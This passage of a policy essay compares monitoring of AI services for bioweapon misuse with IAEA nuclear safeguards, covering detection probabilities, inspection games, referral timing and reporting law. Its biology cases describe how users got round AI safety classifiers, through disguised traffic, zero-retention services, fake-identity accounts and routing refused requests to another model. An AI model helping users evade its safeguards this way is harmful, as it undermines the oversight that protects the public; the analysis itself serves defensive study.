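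The August study's 1% limit on refusing legitimate questions suits a service for programmers, but AI companies already refuse far more than that in biology. Anthropic's retrained classifiers wrongly blocked 21.5% of advanced biology questions, close to the 22% refusal rate that the all-knowing tally needed to stop every attack. The two percentages describe different kinds of question, and no real monitor recognises every piece of an attack, so biology may still need a higher rate. But a company that tolerates many refusals has options that the study's limit rules out.

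Sun and colleagues recommend strengthening defences with something the request records lack, such as reliable identity checks, payments or limits on how quickly new accounts can submit questions.

### Two biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes real cases of both problems, hidden identities and missing logs. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries in its five biology cases. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, but the cases show how hard it can be to find out who is asking.

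The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that might make it spread more easily or evade immunity. Although the request had been blocked, Anthropic was worried enough to investigate because the research was to take place at a military institute.

The investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It disguised where its traffic came from and used a service with zero data retention, so that the content stayed hidden. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and accounts under fake identities. In those accounts, which were outside the zero-retention service, they discussed their customers' frustration with the classifiers. They had built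 a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

Counting flags per account would not have helped much here, because many scientists shared the platform and the most sensitive requests went to a different company. People uncovered the network by following up one blocked request, helped by some logs that existed outside the zero-retention service. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and governments, but the operator regained access within days.

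The second case involved one researcher who used Claude for several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher connected from an unsupported country through servers in the United States and used an automatically generated email name. The exchange contained thousands of messages, far more than the 100 queries in Greenblatt's example.

Blocking appears to have limited the harm more than detection did. Anthropic's classifiers prevented this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic judges that these models mostly provided clerical help with study design and data analysis. Several weeks without a ban would have been more worrying if the models had been more capable.

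Both cases depended on judgment as well as detection. The Next Web reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon. Even among the roughly 35 research efforts that Anthropic found in 30 days of activity it associated with "adversarial state institutions", most were ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires evidence about accounts and institutions, as well as some data retention. Identity checks would have made the first platform harder to run, since its customers would have needed accounts in their own names. They might have revealed less about the bird flu researcher, who worked in what Anthropic calls "a credible institutional context". A passport and a university post would have confirmed that the researcher was a scientist, which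 Anthropic does not dispute, but someone would still have had to read the messages to judge the purpose of the work.

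## How nuclear inspectors set detection goals for a catastrophic diversion

Nuclear inspectors often don't need to ask what somebody intended. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, as nearly all of them have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If enough plutonium for a bomb disappears from a plant, the inspectors don't have to show that anyone is building one. The IAEA's agreements with these countries follow a model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, which covers diversion to nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". An article in the IAEA's bulletin calls these words very important in practice, because they spare the agency from having to find out how a country used the material.

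The IAEA plans its inspections around a stated chance of missing the diversion of one bomb's worth of material, even though that amount could lead to a catastrophe. In its current glossary, the IAEA (2022) says that absolute assurance is impossible and that it offers "credible assurances" instead. The highest detection probability it commonly uses to plan spot checks is 90%. The remaining one in ten chance of a miss is a thousand times the escape rate of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier illustration for an AI service.

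INFCIRC/153 limits how far the agency may go to detect a diversion. Inspections must not hamper a country's economic development, and the agency may ask only for the information it needs. It should use random sampling and concentrate on material that a country could readily turn into weapons.

### How much, how soon and how likely

The objective in INFCIRC/153 is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The IAEA has put numbers on both phrases. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable processing losses. The IAEA bases timeliness on conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

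| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium in other forms, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
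| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that a country already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

The detection goals come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary. They applied to countries where the agency had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity, and the agency could allow more time for detection in other countries. The 2022 edition defines detection time more flexibly, as an estimate of the time available to detect one step on a country's possible route to a weapon. The agency now plans inspections for each country individually. *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012) discusses what this change means for the goal of timely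 detection, which had guided inspections for 40 years.

Detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a diversion if one has happened. The IAEA commonly plans its sampling for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. The false alarm probability is the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when nobody has diverted any. The agency generally keeps this low, for example at 1%, to limit how many innocent discrepancies inspectors have to investigate.

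At plants that handle material as powder or liquid, inspectors struggle to achieve both a high detection probability and a low false alarm probability because no measurement of the material is exact. They compare the amount that should be there with the amount measured, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Suppose that errors in a plant's plutonium balance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 kg. To keep false alarms to 1%, inspectors would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 9.3 kg, and they would detect a real loss of 8 kg only 37% of the time. Accepting false alarms 5% of the time would raise detection to 64%. Halving the measurement error instead would raise detection to 95% with false alarms still at 1%.

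### Choosing which items to check

Much nuclear material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed containers, so inspectors can check a random sample. The IAEA estimates the sample size with this formula, rounded up to a whole number:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of items, *d* is the number that would have to be missing to make up a significant quantity, and *β* is the accepted chance of a miss.

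In a store of 100 items that each contain 1 kg of plutonium, a country would have to empty eight to get a significant quantity. For a 90% chance of detection, *β* is 0.1. The formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)), or 25.01, which rounds up to 26. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation shows that 25 are enough. Inspectors can therefore leave three-quarters of the store unchecked and still have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty item.

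Each of the eight empty items has about a 75% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all eight are left out is 0.75^8, or about 10%. Greenblatt's escape rate uses the same calculation, with harmful queries in place of empty items and the detection rate per query in place of the share of items checked.

The sample size depends heavily on how many items the country has to take:

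| Plutonium in each of 100 items | Items that make up 8 kg | Items to check for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 90 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 69 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 26 |
| 0.4 kg | 20 | 11 |

Checking only a sample of items saves inspectors little work when a single item contains a significant quantity. Similarly, repeated monitoring helps little against an attacker who needs only one answer. Inspectors save much more work by accepting a lower chance of detection. With 1 kg items, they need to check nine for a 50% chance of detection but only three for a 20% chance.

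A country could also take a little from every item. Removing 80 grams from each of the 100 would yield 8 kg and leave every item 8% short, which a quick check might not reveal. Inspectors can use quick methods on part of the sample to look for empty containers and more precise methods on the rest to look for small shortfalls.

To detect a diversion, inspectors must therefore select a defective item and recognise it. If they checked 26 items in the 1 kg example but recognised an empty one only half the time, their chance of detecting the diversion would fall from 90% to about two-thirds. An AI service can run an automated monitor on every query, which makes selection easier, but a harmful query is harder to recognise because it may look like a student's question.

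### Why a detection probability below one may be enough

Inspectors also try to deter countries from diverting material. INFCIRC/153 includes deterrence "by the risk of early detection" in its objective. A country that might be caught has to weigh the value of a weapon against the risk of sanctions, isolation or a military attack.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the arms control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing in which the inspected party chooses whether to cheat and can take the inspector's methods into account.

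A simplified game with invented payoffs shows why imperfect detection can deter a country from diverting nuclear material. The country gains *g* if it diverts material undetected, loses *L* if inspectors expose it, and gets nothing if it stays honest. If the chance of detection is *p*, diversion has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*. Staying honest is better whenever *p* is greater than *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*).

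| Loss from exposure, compared with the gain from success | Detection probability that deters |
|---|---|
| Nine times as large | Above 10% |
| Four times as large | Above 20% |
| Equal | Above 50% |
| One-ninth as large | Above 90% |
| No loss | None |

A 90% chance of detection deters any country that would lose more from exposure than a ninth of what it would gain from success. At 20%, the lowest detection probability the IAEA commonly uses, a country is deterred if it would lose more than four times what it could gain. Both thresholds hold only if the country calculates sensibly and believes the inspectors' figures. The IAEA says deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify, though it expects better detection to deter more.

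The inspector also has to decide whether to inspect, because inspections cost money. Suppose the country would gain 10 from an undetected diversion and lose 30 from a detected one, so any chance of detection above 25% deters it. The inspector loses 1 from a visit, 100 from an undetected diversion and 20 from a detected one. Every visit detects a diversion if there is one.

The inspector would skip the visit to save its cost if it knew the country would not divert material, but the country would divert if it knew no inspector was coming. When neither side can commit in advance, in equilibrium the inspector visits 25% of the time and the country diverts once in every 80 opportunities. The inspector's average cost is 1.25.

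If the inspector announces that it will visit at random slightly more than 25% of the time, and the country believes it, the country's best choice is never to divert. The inspector's average loss then falls to just over 0.25, because only visits contribute to it. Avenhaus and colleagues call this approach leadership and show that it applies naturally to inspection.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses games in which the inspected party can count the inspector's visits and may cheat more than once. If the inspector can commit to its strategy, the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain. Once a country knows it has had its last inspection of the year, the prospect of another no longer deters it from cheating, which is one argument for the IAEA's short-notice and unannounced inspections.

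An AI company could apply the same idea by publicising its monitoring and police referrals while keeping the triggers secret, much as in Greenblatt's plan.

A 10% escape rate is less alarming if deterrence makes attempts rare. If one country tried to divert material every ten years and 10% of attempts escaped detection, one would succeed every century on average. If deterrence reduced this to one attempt every 200 years, one would succeed every 2,000 years, even with no improvement in inspections. The IAEA has acknowledged that its role as a warning system and deterrent matters in very few real cases, if any. Much of its work reassures countries that their neighbours are keeping their promises, since distrust could lead a country to want nuclear weapons.

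A country may also have to escape detection more than once. If it wanted five weapons and each diversion had an independent 90% chance of detection, the chance of all five going unnoticed would be 1 in 100,000. Even one weapon can require several steps. In one route the IAEA gives as an example, a country diverts spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and converts the product to metal at an undeclared site. If inspectors had independent chances of 50%, 50% and 20% of detecting these steps, they would have an 80% chance of detecting at least one.

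### Criticisms of the goals

Critics often argue that the significant quantities are too high, because a skilled weapons designer might need less material. If so, a country could obtain enough for a weapon without reaching the amount that inspectors plan to detect.

Under the sampling formula, if 4 kg of plutonium were enough, the inspectors who checked 26 of the 100 items would have about a 70% chance of detecting the diversion, instead of 90%. They would have to check 44 to restore the 90%. One defence of the existing figures is that smaller thefts still carry a real risk of exposure and a lower threshold would make inspections more expensive everywhere. This defence is weaker where a plant's measurement errors are large, because those errors can hide a small loss.

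The timeliness goals also seem long compared with the conversion times. A country that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the weapon's metal parts in 7 to 10 days, about three weeks before the inspectors returned. If it took oxides instead, it could finish in one to three weeks. The 2001 glossary called for detection times that corresponded only approximately to conversion times, but the goal for the most dangerous materials was well above the range of those times.

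The IAEA can reply that transport and assembly take additional time, and that conversion times assume a country has prepared everything else in secret. Randomly timed visits would also help, even without more of them. If they averaged one every 30 days, the chance of at least one visit would be about 28% within any 10 days and about 50% within 21 days. This might deter a country with much to lose, but it would not reliably detect a diversion before the metal parts were ready, and someone would still have to respond after detection.

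A larger weakness became clear in 1991, when inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq after the Gulf War, much of it at undeclared sites. Iraq's comprehensive agreement with the IAEA covered all its nuclear material, but routine inspections had concentrated on the material and facilities it had declared. A 90% chance of finding an empty container at a declared site does not help inspectors detect material made elsewhere.

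A country will choose the route on which inspectors are least likely to catch it. If it faced a 90% chance of detection at a declared store and a 5% chance at a secret plant, the 5% would be a better measure of the whole system.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform, Programme 93+2, to check whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. The reform led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can accept. It gives inspectors more information about nuclear research, uranium mines and trade in specialised equipment, and access to more places, sometimes at two hours' notice. Inspectors can also collect dust and other samples that may reveal undeclared work. By the end of 2025, 144 countries had additional protocols in force.

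These powers make a secret plant harder to hide, but there is no detection figure for secret plants comparable to the 90% for a known store, because inspectors can't randomly sample places they don't know about. The IAEA therefore aims for credible assurance that a country has no undeclared material or activities, based on everything the agency knows about that country. This goal is broader than counting declared material, but harder for outsiders to verify.

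The American think tank FDD (2017) criticised the agency for publishing less and less technical information about whether it met its goals. In 2000, the agency's annual evaluation measured its results against its quantity and timeliness targets. The move to a separate plan for each country may explain part of the change, since a single score would mean less when the targets differ. But a detection goal is less reassuring if outsiders can't see how often inspectors meet it.

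### How far the comparison holds for AI services

The IAEA's goals show that an organisation can guard against a catastrophe while accepting a stated chance of missing it. Whether an AI company can accept a similar chance depends on how closely its problem resembles the inspectors'.

Inspectors can count nuclear material. If 8 kg leaves a store, the shortage stays detectable until someone replaces the material or falsifies the evidence. An AI model can explain a technique repeatedly without leaving any shortage for its developer to find, so the company can only count the answers the model has given. Isak and Dressman's monitor does this with a list of the parts of known attacks.

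The IAEA also tracks discrepancies over time, because a country might remove small amounts repeatedly until it has enough for a weapon. An AI company that deletes its logs after 30 days can't use them to connect questions that an attacker spreads over a longer period. A country can also return diverted material to safeguards if inspectors find it, but an AI company can't take back an answer that an attacker has already received.

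A significant quantity is also harder to define for information. The IAEA can use eight kilograms of plutonium as the threshold for every country, but a novice might need 100 answers where a trained biologist needs one. The IAEA deals with differences in preparation by assuming that a country has finished the rest of the weapon. An AI company that made the same assumption would plan for an attacker who already had the laboratory, the materials and most of the skills. It might then be able to safely allow very few answers.

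For an AI company, the equivalent of conversion time is the period between when the attacker gets the last answer they need and when they finish the weapon. If months of laboratory work remain, an alarm a few weeks after that answer could still be timely, provided the police can find the person and act. If the attacker is close to finishing, even an alarm on the same day could be too late.

Inspectors deal with governments that have accepted inspection. A country must keep accounts of its nuclear material, describe its facilities and let inspectors in. If the IAEA can't verify that the country hasn't diverted any material, the agency's governing board can report the matter to bodies including the UN Security Council without first proving that the country was building a bomb, but it must give the country a chance to reassure it.

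An AI company usually starts with an account name and some text, but it could still borrow the rule about who has to provide the evidence. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic didn't know whether the research was meant for a weapon. It could refuse advanced help to anyone who couldn't document the purpose of such work, without having to decide whether that person was a terrorist. The burden would again fall mainly on independent scientists and students.

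False alarms are also much easier to manage with a few hundred facilities than with millions of people. If inspectors ran 500 statistical tests a year with a 1% false alarm probability, they would have about five false alarms to investigate. The same rate on a service with a million legitimate accounts would produce 10,000.

The comparison is weakest on deterrence. A government that is caught must still run its country afterwards, while a user who loses an anonymous account may lose only the few minutes it takes to open another. That makes *L* close to zero in the inspection game, so no realistic detection probability would deter such a user. Identity checks and a credible threat of prosecution would raise *L* for most people, but they would do little to deter someone who expected to die in the attack or didn't care about prison.

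The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that timely warning, as applied to states, doesn't carry over directly to terrorist groups. It adds that small diversions could matter more when a group wants only a few weapons. Such a group would have to escape detection fewer times than a country that wanted an arsenal.

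Suppose ten people a year consider using an AI service to build a biological weapon, and the service would catch 90% of those who tried. If the risk of exposure deterred eight of them, two would still try each year, and on average one would escape detection every five years. The service would need a far lower escape rate for those who still try than the IAEA accepts for a country, unless other barriers were likely to stop them.

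An AI company could still state its goal in the IAEA's form. For example, it might aim for a 90% chance of identifying any user who seeks 20 useful answers about a weapon, no later than a week after the twentieth, while flagging at most 0.1% of legitimate accounts. If the company had an independent chance of detecting each query and could link all of a user's queries to one person, it would need to catch about 11% of them. For an attacker who needed only five answers, it would need to catch about 37%. Outsiders would learn more from these targets than from a promise to block misuse, because they could see which attackers the company expects to miss.

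## From an alarm to an intervention

After an AI company identifies a would-be attacker, someone at the company still has to read the flagged conversations and decide whether to call the police. The police then have to find the person, gather evidence and act within the interdiction window, which is the time between a credible alarm and the last moment when authorities could still stop the attack. Nuclear inspectors set their timeliness goals with a similar limit in mind.

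### The critical detection point

Engineers who protect nuclear plants and other guarded sites use a standard method to work out whether an alarm comes in time. *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a textbook by Mary Lynn Garcia of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, explains it. The engineer lists the steps an intruder must take, with the chance of detection and the time needed at each one. The engineer then counts only alarms up to the critical detection point, which is the last point at which the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive.

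Suppose a thief has to get past a fence, a door and a vault, with a sensor at the start of each step, and the guards take five minutes to respond (the figures are invented).

| Step | Chance of detection | Time the step takes | Time the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 1 minute | 8 minutes |
| Door | 50% | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Vault | 90% | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |

The three sensors together have a 97.5% chance of detecting the thief. But an alarm at the vault brings the guards a minute too late, so the critical detection point is the door. The chance of a timely alarm is therefore only 75%. Swapping the fence and vault sensors would raise it to 95% without changing the overall chance of detection. Faster guards or a thicker vault door would also help.

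Sandia's EASI model (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) also accounts for the chance that the alarm message fails to reach the guards and for variation in the intruder's and guards' times around their averages. It estimates the chance that guards arrive before the intruder finishes, but not the chance that they then win, which requires a separate calculation.

### A 60-day attempt

Suppose an attacker spreads 100 queries evenly over 60 days and finishes the weapon on the last day. If each query has a 5% chance of detection, as in Greenblatt's example, the first flag comes on the 20th query on average, which is day 12. If the company then takes 5 days to review the case and the police need 30 days to investigate, the police act on day 47, with 13 days to spare.

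Many attackers will be flagged later than average. The police need the first flag by day 25, when the attacker has sent 41 queries, and the chance of a flag by then is 88%. The other 12% of attempts succeed, even though the company eventually flags nearly all of them. That success rate is about 20 times Greenblatt's escape rate of 0.6%.

| Days from first flag to police action | Last day on which a first flag is useful | Chance of a flag by then |
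|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 99.4% |
| 7 | 53 | 99% |
| 35 | 25 | 88% |
| 50 | 10 | 56% |

Unpredictable delays lower the chance of acting in time. If half of investigations took 10 days and half took 50, the average would still be 30 days, but that chance would fall from 88% to 66%.

The order of the work matters even more. If the attacker still has at least 35 days of laboratory work left after the last answer, the police have time to respond to a flag on any of the 100 queries, and the chance of a timely flag returns to 99.4%. But if the attacker sets up the laboratory first and makes all 100 queries in the final 30 days, the police will be too late even if the monitors flag every query.

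These figures also assume that the company refers every attacker it flags and that the police always stop them in time. If the company referred only half of them, and the police stopped four in five of those, the 88% would fall to 35%. Improving decisions about whom to refer would then help more than improving the classifiers.

### Aum Shinrikyo's years of warnings

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own buildings, but its weapons programmes still took years. It began working on biological weapons in 1990 and released biological agents several times without any known deaths. In 1993 it turned to the nerve agent sarin. It used sarin to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and to attack the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

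The authorities had many warnings. In 1989 a lawyer who opposed Aum disappeared with his wife and baby son, and an Aum badge turned up in their home. In 1993 people living near Aum's Tokyo building complained about a stench. Aum refused to let officials inspect the building, so they collected fluid from outside it. Years passed before anyone tested the fluid and found anthrax. In July 1994, soon after the Matsumoto attack, villagers near Aum's main compound complained of fumes.

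Police found traces of sarin production in soil near that compound in late 1994, about four months before the subway attack. That was enough time for a 35-day response more than three times over. But the police were cautious about moving against a religious organisation, several regional forces shared the case, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin. In Matsumoto, investigators had spent months suspecting a local man who had called for help and whose wife was among the worst injured.

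On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported the soil finding. Aum destroyed most of its sarin and disguised the production plant, which disrupted the programme without ending it. When its leaders learned that a large police raid was coming, they ordered the subway attack to divert the police. The raid took place on 22 March, two days after the attack.

Aum is evidence that an interdiction window can last for months. But it had many members and large buildings for neighbours to notice, whereas a small team might attract less attention and work faster with AI's help. The police failure is also a reason to be careful with the 30 days in the example, because police may take far longer to act on a good warning.

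### What a ban achieves

A company can ban an account within minutes, without evidence that would satisfy a court. The ban may slow the attacker down, which in physical security is called delay. If finding a replacement service added 20 days to the 60-day attempt, a first flag would be useful until day 45, and the chance of a timely flag would rise from 88% to 98%.

That extra time prevents an attack only if someone uses it. A banned user can come back, as the operator in Anthropic's chikungunya case did within days, or go to another company. If nobody tells the police, the company can no longer see what the person is doing and nobody else is investigating them.

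A ban also warns the user, who may then hide evidence or rush an attack, as Aum did before the raid. Police might prefer the company to leave a suspect's account open for a few days so they can watch it, but the company would have to be confident that it was blocking every dangerous answer. It makes sense for the company and the police to agree on this before a case arises.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

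The best-known case of a ban without a referral involved guns. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed herself. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

An automated system had flagged the account. Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company to contact the police. Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use* relays these details from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI decided not to refer the account to the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

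After police named the shooter, OpenAI found that she had used a second account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canadian ministers. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it had failed to detect her.

O'Leary's letter also described changes to the referral criteria. OpenAI now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user even if the user has not discussed a target, means and timing. She wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She said only that the changes were made "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it asked for the exact date. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT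 messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Canada's AI minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

Detection worked in this case, at least for the first account, and seven months was ample time for a 35-day response. The failure to refer the case to police mattered more than any delay. It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The messages might have given officers a reason to do more, or only led to another visit.

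British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the attack could have been prevented. In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share that history. Bruno (2026), a cybersecurity expert, warns in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* against assuming that one report would certainly have stopped the shooter.

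### Whom companies refer

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), trained staff review flagged conversations alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured risk criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". When it bans someone, it also tries to ban their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones.

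In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on how OpenAI had handled requests about weapons. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer, and some received step-by-step guidance, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but reported none of the cases to the authorities. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* cites people familiar with the matter as its source for the decision not to report the cases, and includes OpenAI's reply that it reports conversations when it finds an imminent and credible risk.

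Some of these users may have been testing the safeguards. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether similar requests to other companies' chatbots were malicious or stress tests. So the absence of referrals doesn't prove that OpenAI let hundreds of attackers go. But Greenblatt's plan relies on the FBI to investigate people whom monitors catch seeking help with such weapons, and OpenAI apparently caught many people doing this and told nobody outside the company.

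OpenAI has since reported making far more referrals of all kinds. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal put the company's usual number at 15 to 30 a year, according to Inshorts' short summary of the story, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. In October OpenAI said it had made more than 200 in the third quarter. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, more than 26 times the top of the earlier range.

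Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place and that outsiders can't check the number. The increase could come from a lower threshold, better detection or more violent users. Readers also can't tell from the total how many referrals concerned chemical or biological weapons. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* summarizes testimony that OpenAI's Brian Fishman gave to a British public inquiry, and it describes the referrals as cases of credible and imminent attack planning. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so this description needs confirmation. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

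*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. The company banned him and notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. He later said he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by early September.

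The second case was faster. A woman in Florida told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote about a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, people at Anthropic reviewed them, and the company alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

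A delay from Friday to Tuesday would matter little in a project that takes months, but it is a long time if someone already has a rifle and a target. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for not specifying who makes these decisions, how fast, by what threshold, or what happens to cases below it. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent.

### Does an imminence test suit a slow project?

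Both people Anthropic reported had named a target and claimed to have a gun. Someone in the first weeks of a biological weapons project may have no target or materials and still have months of work ahead. Even if that person is serious, the attack is not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word.

In the 60-day example, a company that waited until the attacker was two weeks from finishing would call the police on day 46. If the police still needed 30 days, they would act on day 76, 16 days after the attacker finished. Under a strict imminence test, the referral comes after the critical detection point whenever police need more time to act than the period that counts as imminent.

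A defender of the test could reply that police don't always need 30 days. Officers can make an arrest within hours when a suspect has announced a target and a weapon, but may need weeks to learn whether a few disturbing questions point to a real threat. A company that waits gives them stronger evidence and a simpler job. Waiting also spares many people a police visit over a novel or a dark joke.

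This reply works better for shootings than for mass-casualty weapons. Someone planning a shooting may say things that make the danger obvious, but someone working on a mass-casualty weapon may never send such a message. Their last visible step on an AI service could be an ordinary question about laboratory equipment. Waiting for clearer evidence is reasonable only if it is likely to appear while the police still have time to use it.

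Under OpenAI's newer criteria, reviewers no longer need a stated target, means and timing, but they still look for a potential risk of imminent violence. For slow projects, a reviewer could ask whether the evidence is credible and whether waiting would leave the police too little time. This test would give the same answer as the imminence test for an armed person with a target, but it would lead to an earlier call to the police about someone working on a pathogen.

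The evidence required for a referral could also depend on the possible harm. A 50% chance of a shooting that kills eight people amounts to four expected deaths, while a 1% chance of an outbreak that kills 10,000 amounts to 100. This is a reason to refer possible weapons-makers on weaker evidence. But if the threshold were too low, many virologists would also be referred to the police, so reviewers would need the training to recognise legitimate research.

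### What the law requires

As of December 2026, American law mostly permits such referrals without requiring them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars the providers it covers from giving the government the content of users' communications without legal process. A provider may do so, however, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. In 2002 Congress removed a requirement that the danger be "immediate", so the exception is less strict than an imminence test. A company might still doubt whether the first month of a year-long project is an emergency. It is also unsettled how far the act covers conversations with an AI model.

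Governments can also ask for data in an emergency. OpenAI received 10 such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. But police can only make a request if they already suspect someone, so these requests don't help when only the company has seen the warning signs.

No federal law generally requires an AI company to report a user who asks about biological weapons. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which a Texas congressman introduced in June 2026, would require companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents involving their AI systems, according to PYMNTS. These include models trying to evade human oversight. The bill mainly covers what AI systems do, so it would not create a general duty to report dangerous users.

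Canadian privacy law allows companies to disclose personal information if they believe that there is a risk of significant harm or that someone will break the law, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. Bill C-34, the government's digital safety bill, would require AI chatbot companies to reduce specified risks and publish safety plans. British Columbia had asked for a requirement to report violent content to the police, but the province's attorney general said the bill lacked one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). On 1 December a parliamentary committee was still studying the bill, and the minister responsible said he was open to reasonable amendments, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship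 Concerns*.

The European Union comes closest to a general duty to report. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If a host becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly report its suspicion and what it knows to the authorities. The crime may have happened already, be under way or be "likely to take place", and it doesn't have to be imminent.

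Article 18 applies only if the host has a suspicion, and the act imposes no general obligation to monitor users. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot is a hosting service, since it stores users' messages, as a host does, but also writes the replies. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, though that alone doesn't establish that Article 18 covers every ChatGPT conversation.

### Two existing reporting systems

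American online services that find apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, or face fines. They don't have to search for such material, but they must preserve what they report for a year. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement agencies, as OpenAI explains in its report on the subject.

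OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Its average quarterly total was roughly 300 times the 200 referrals it made to police in the following quarter, though the comparison is loose because several reports can concern the same user or image. The volume still shows that an AI company can run a large-scale reporting system when the law requires one.

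Abuse images are easier to report than weapons requests because the images are themselves illegal and software can match many of them to known ones. A question about a virus is usually legal, and its meaning depends on who asked it and why. The most useful part of the NCMEC model may be its clearing house, since a specialist body could assess ambiguous biology cases that a local police officer would struggle to understand.

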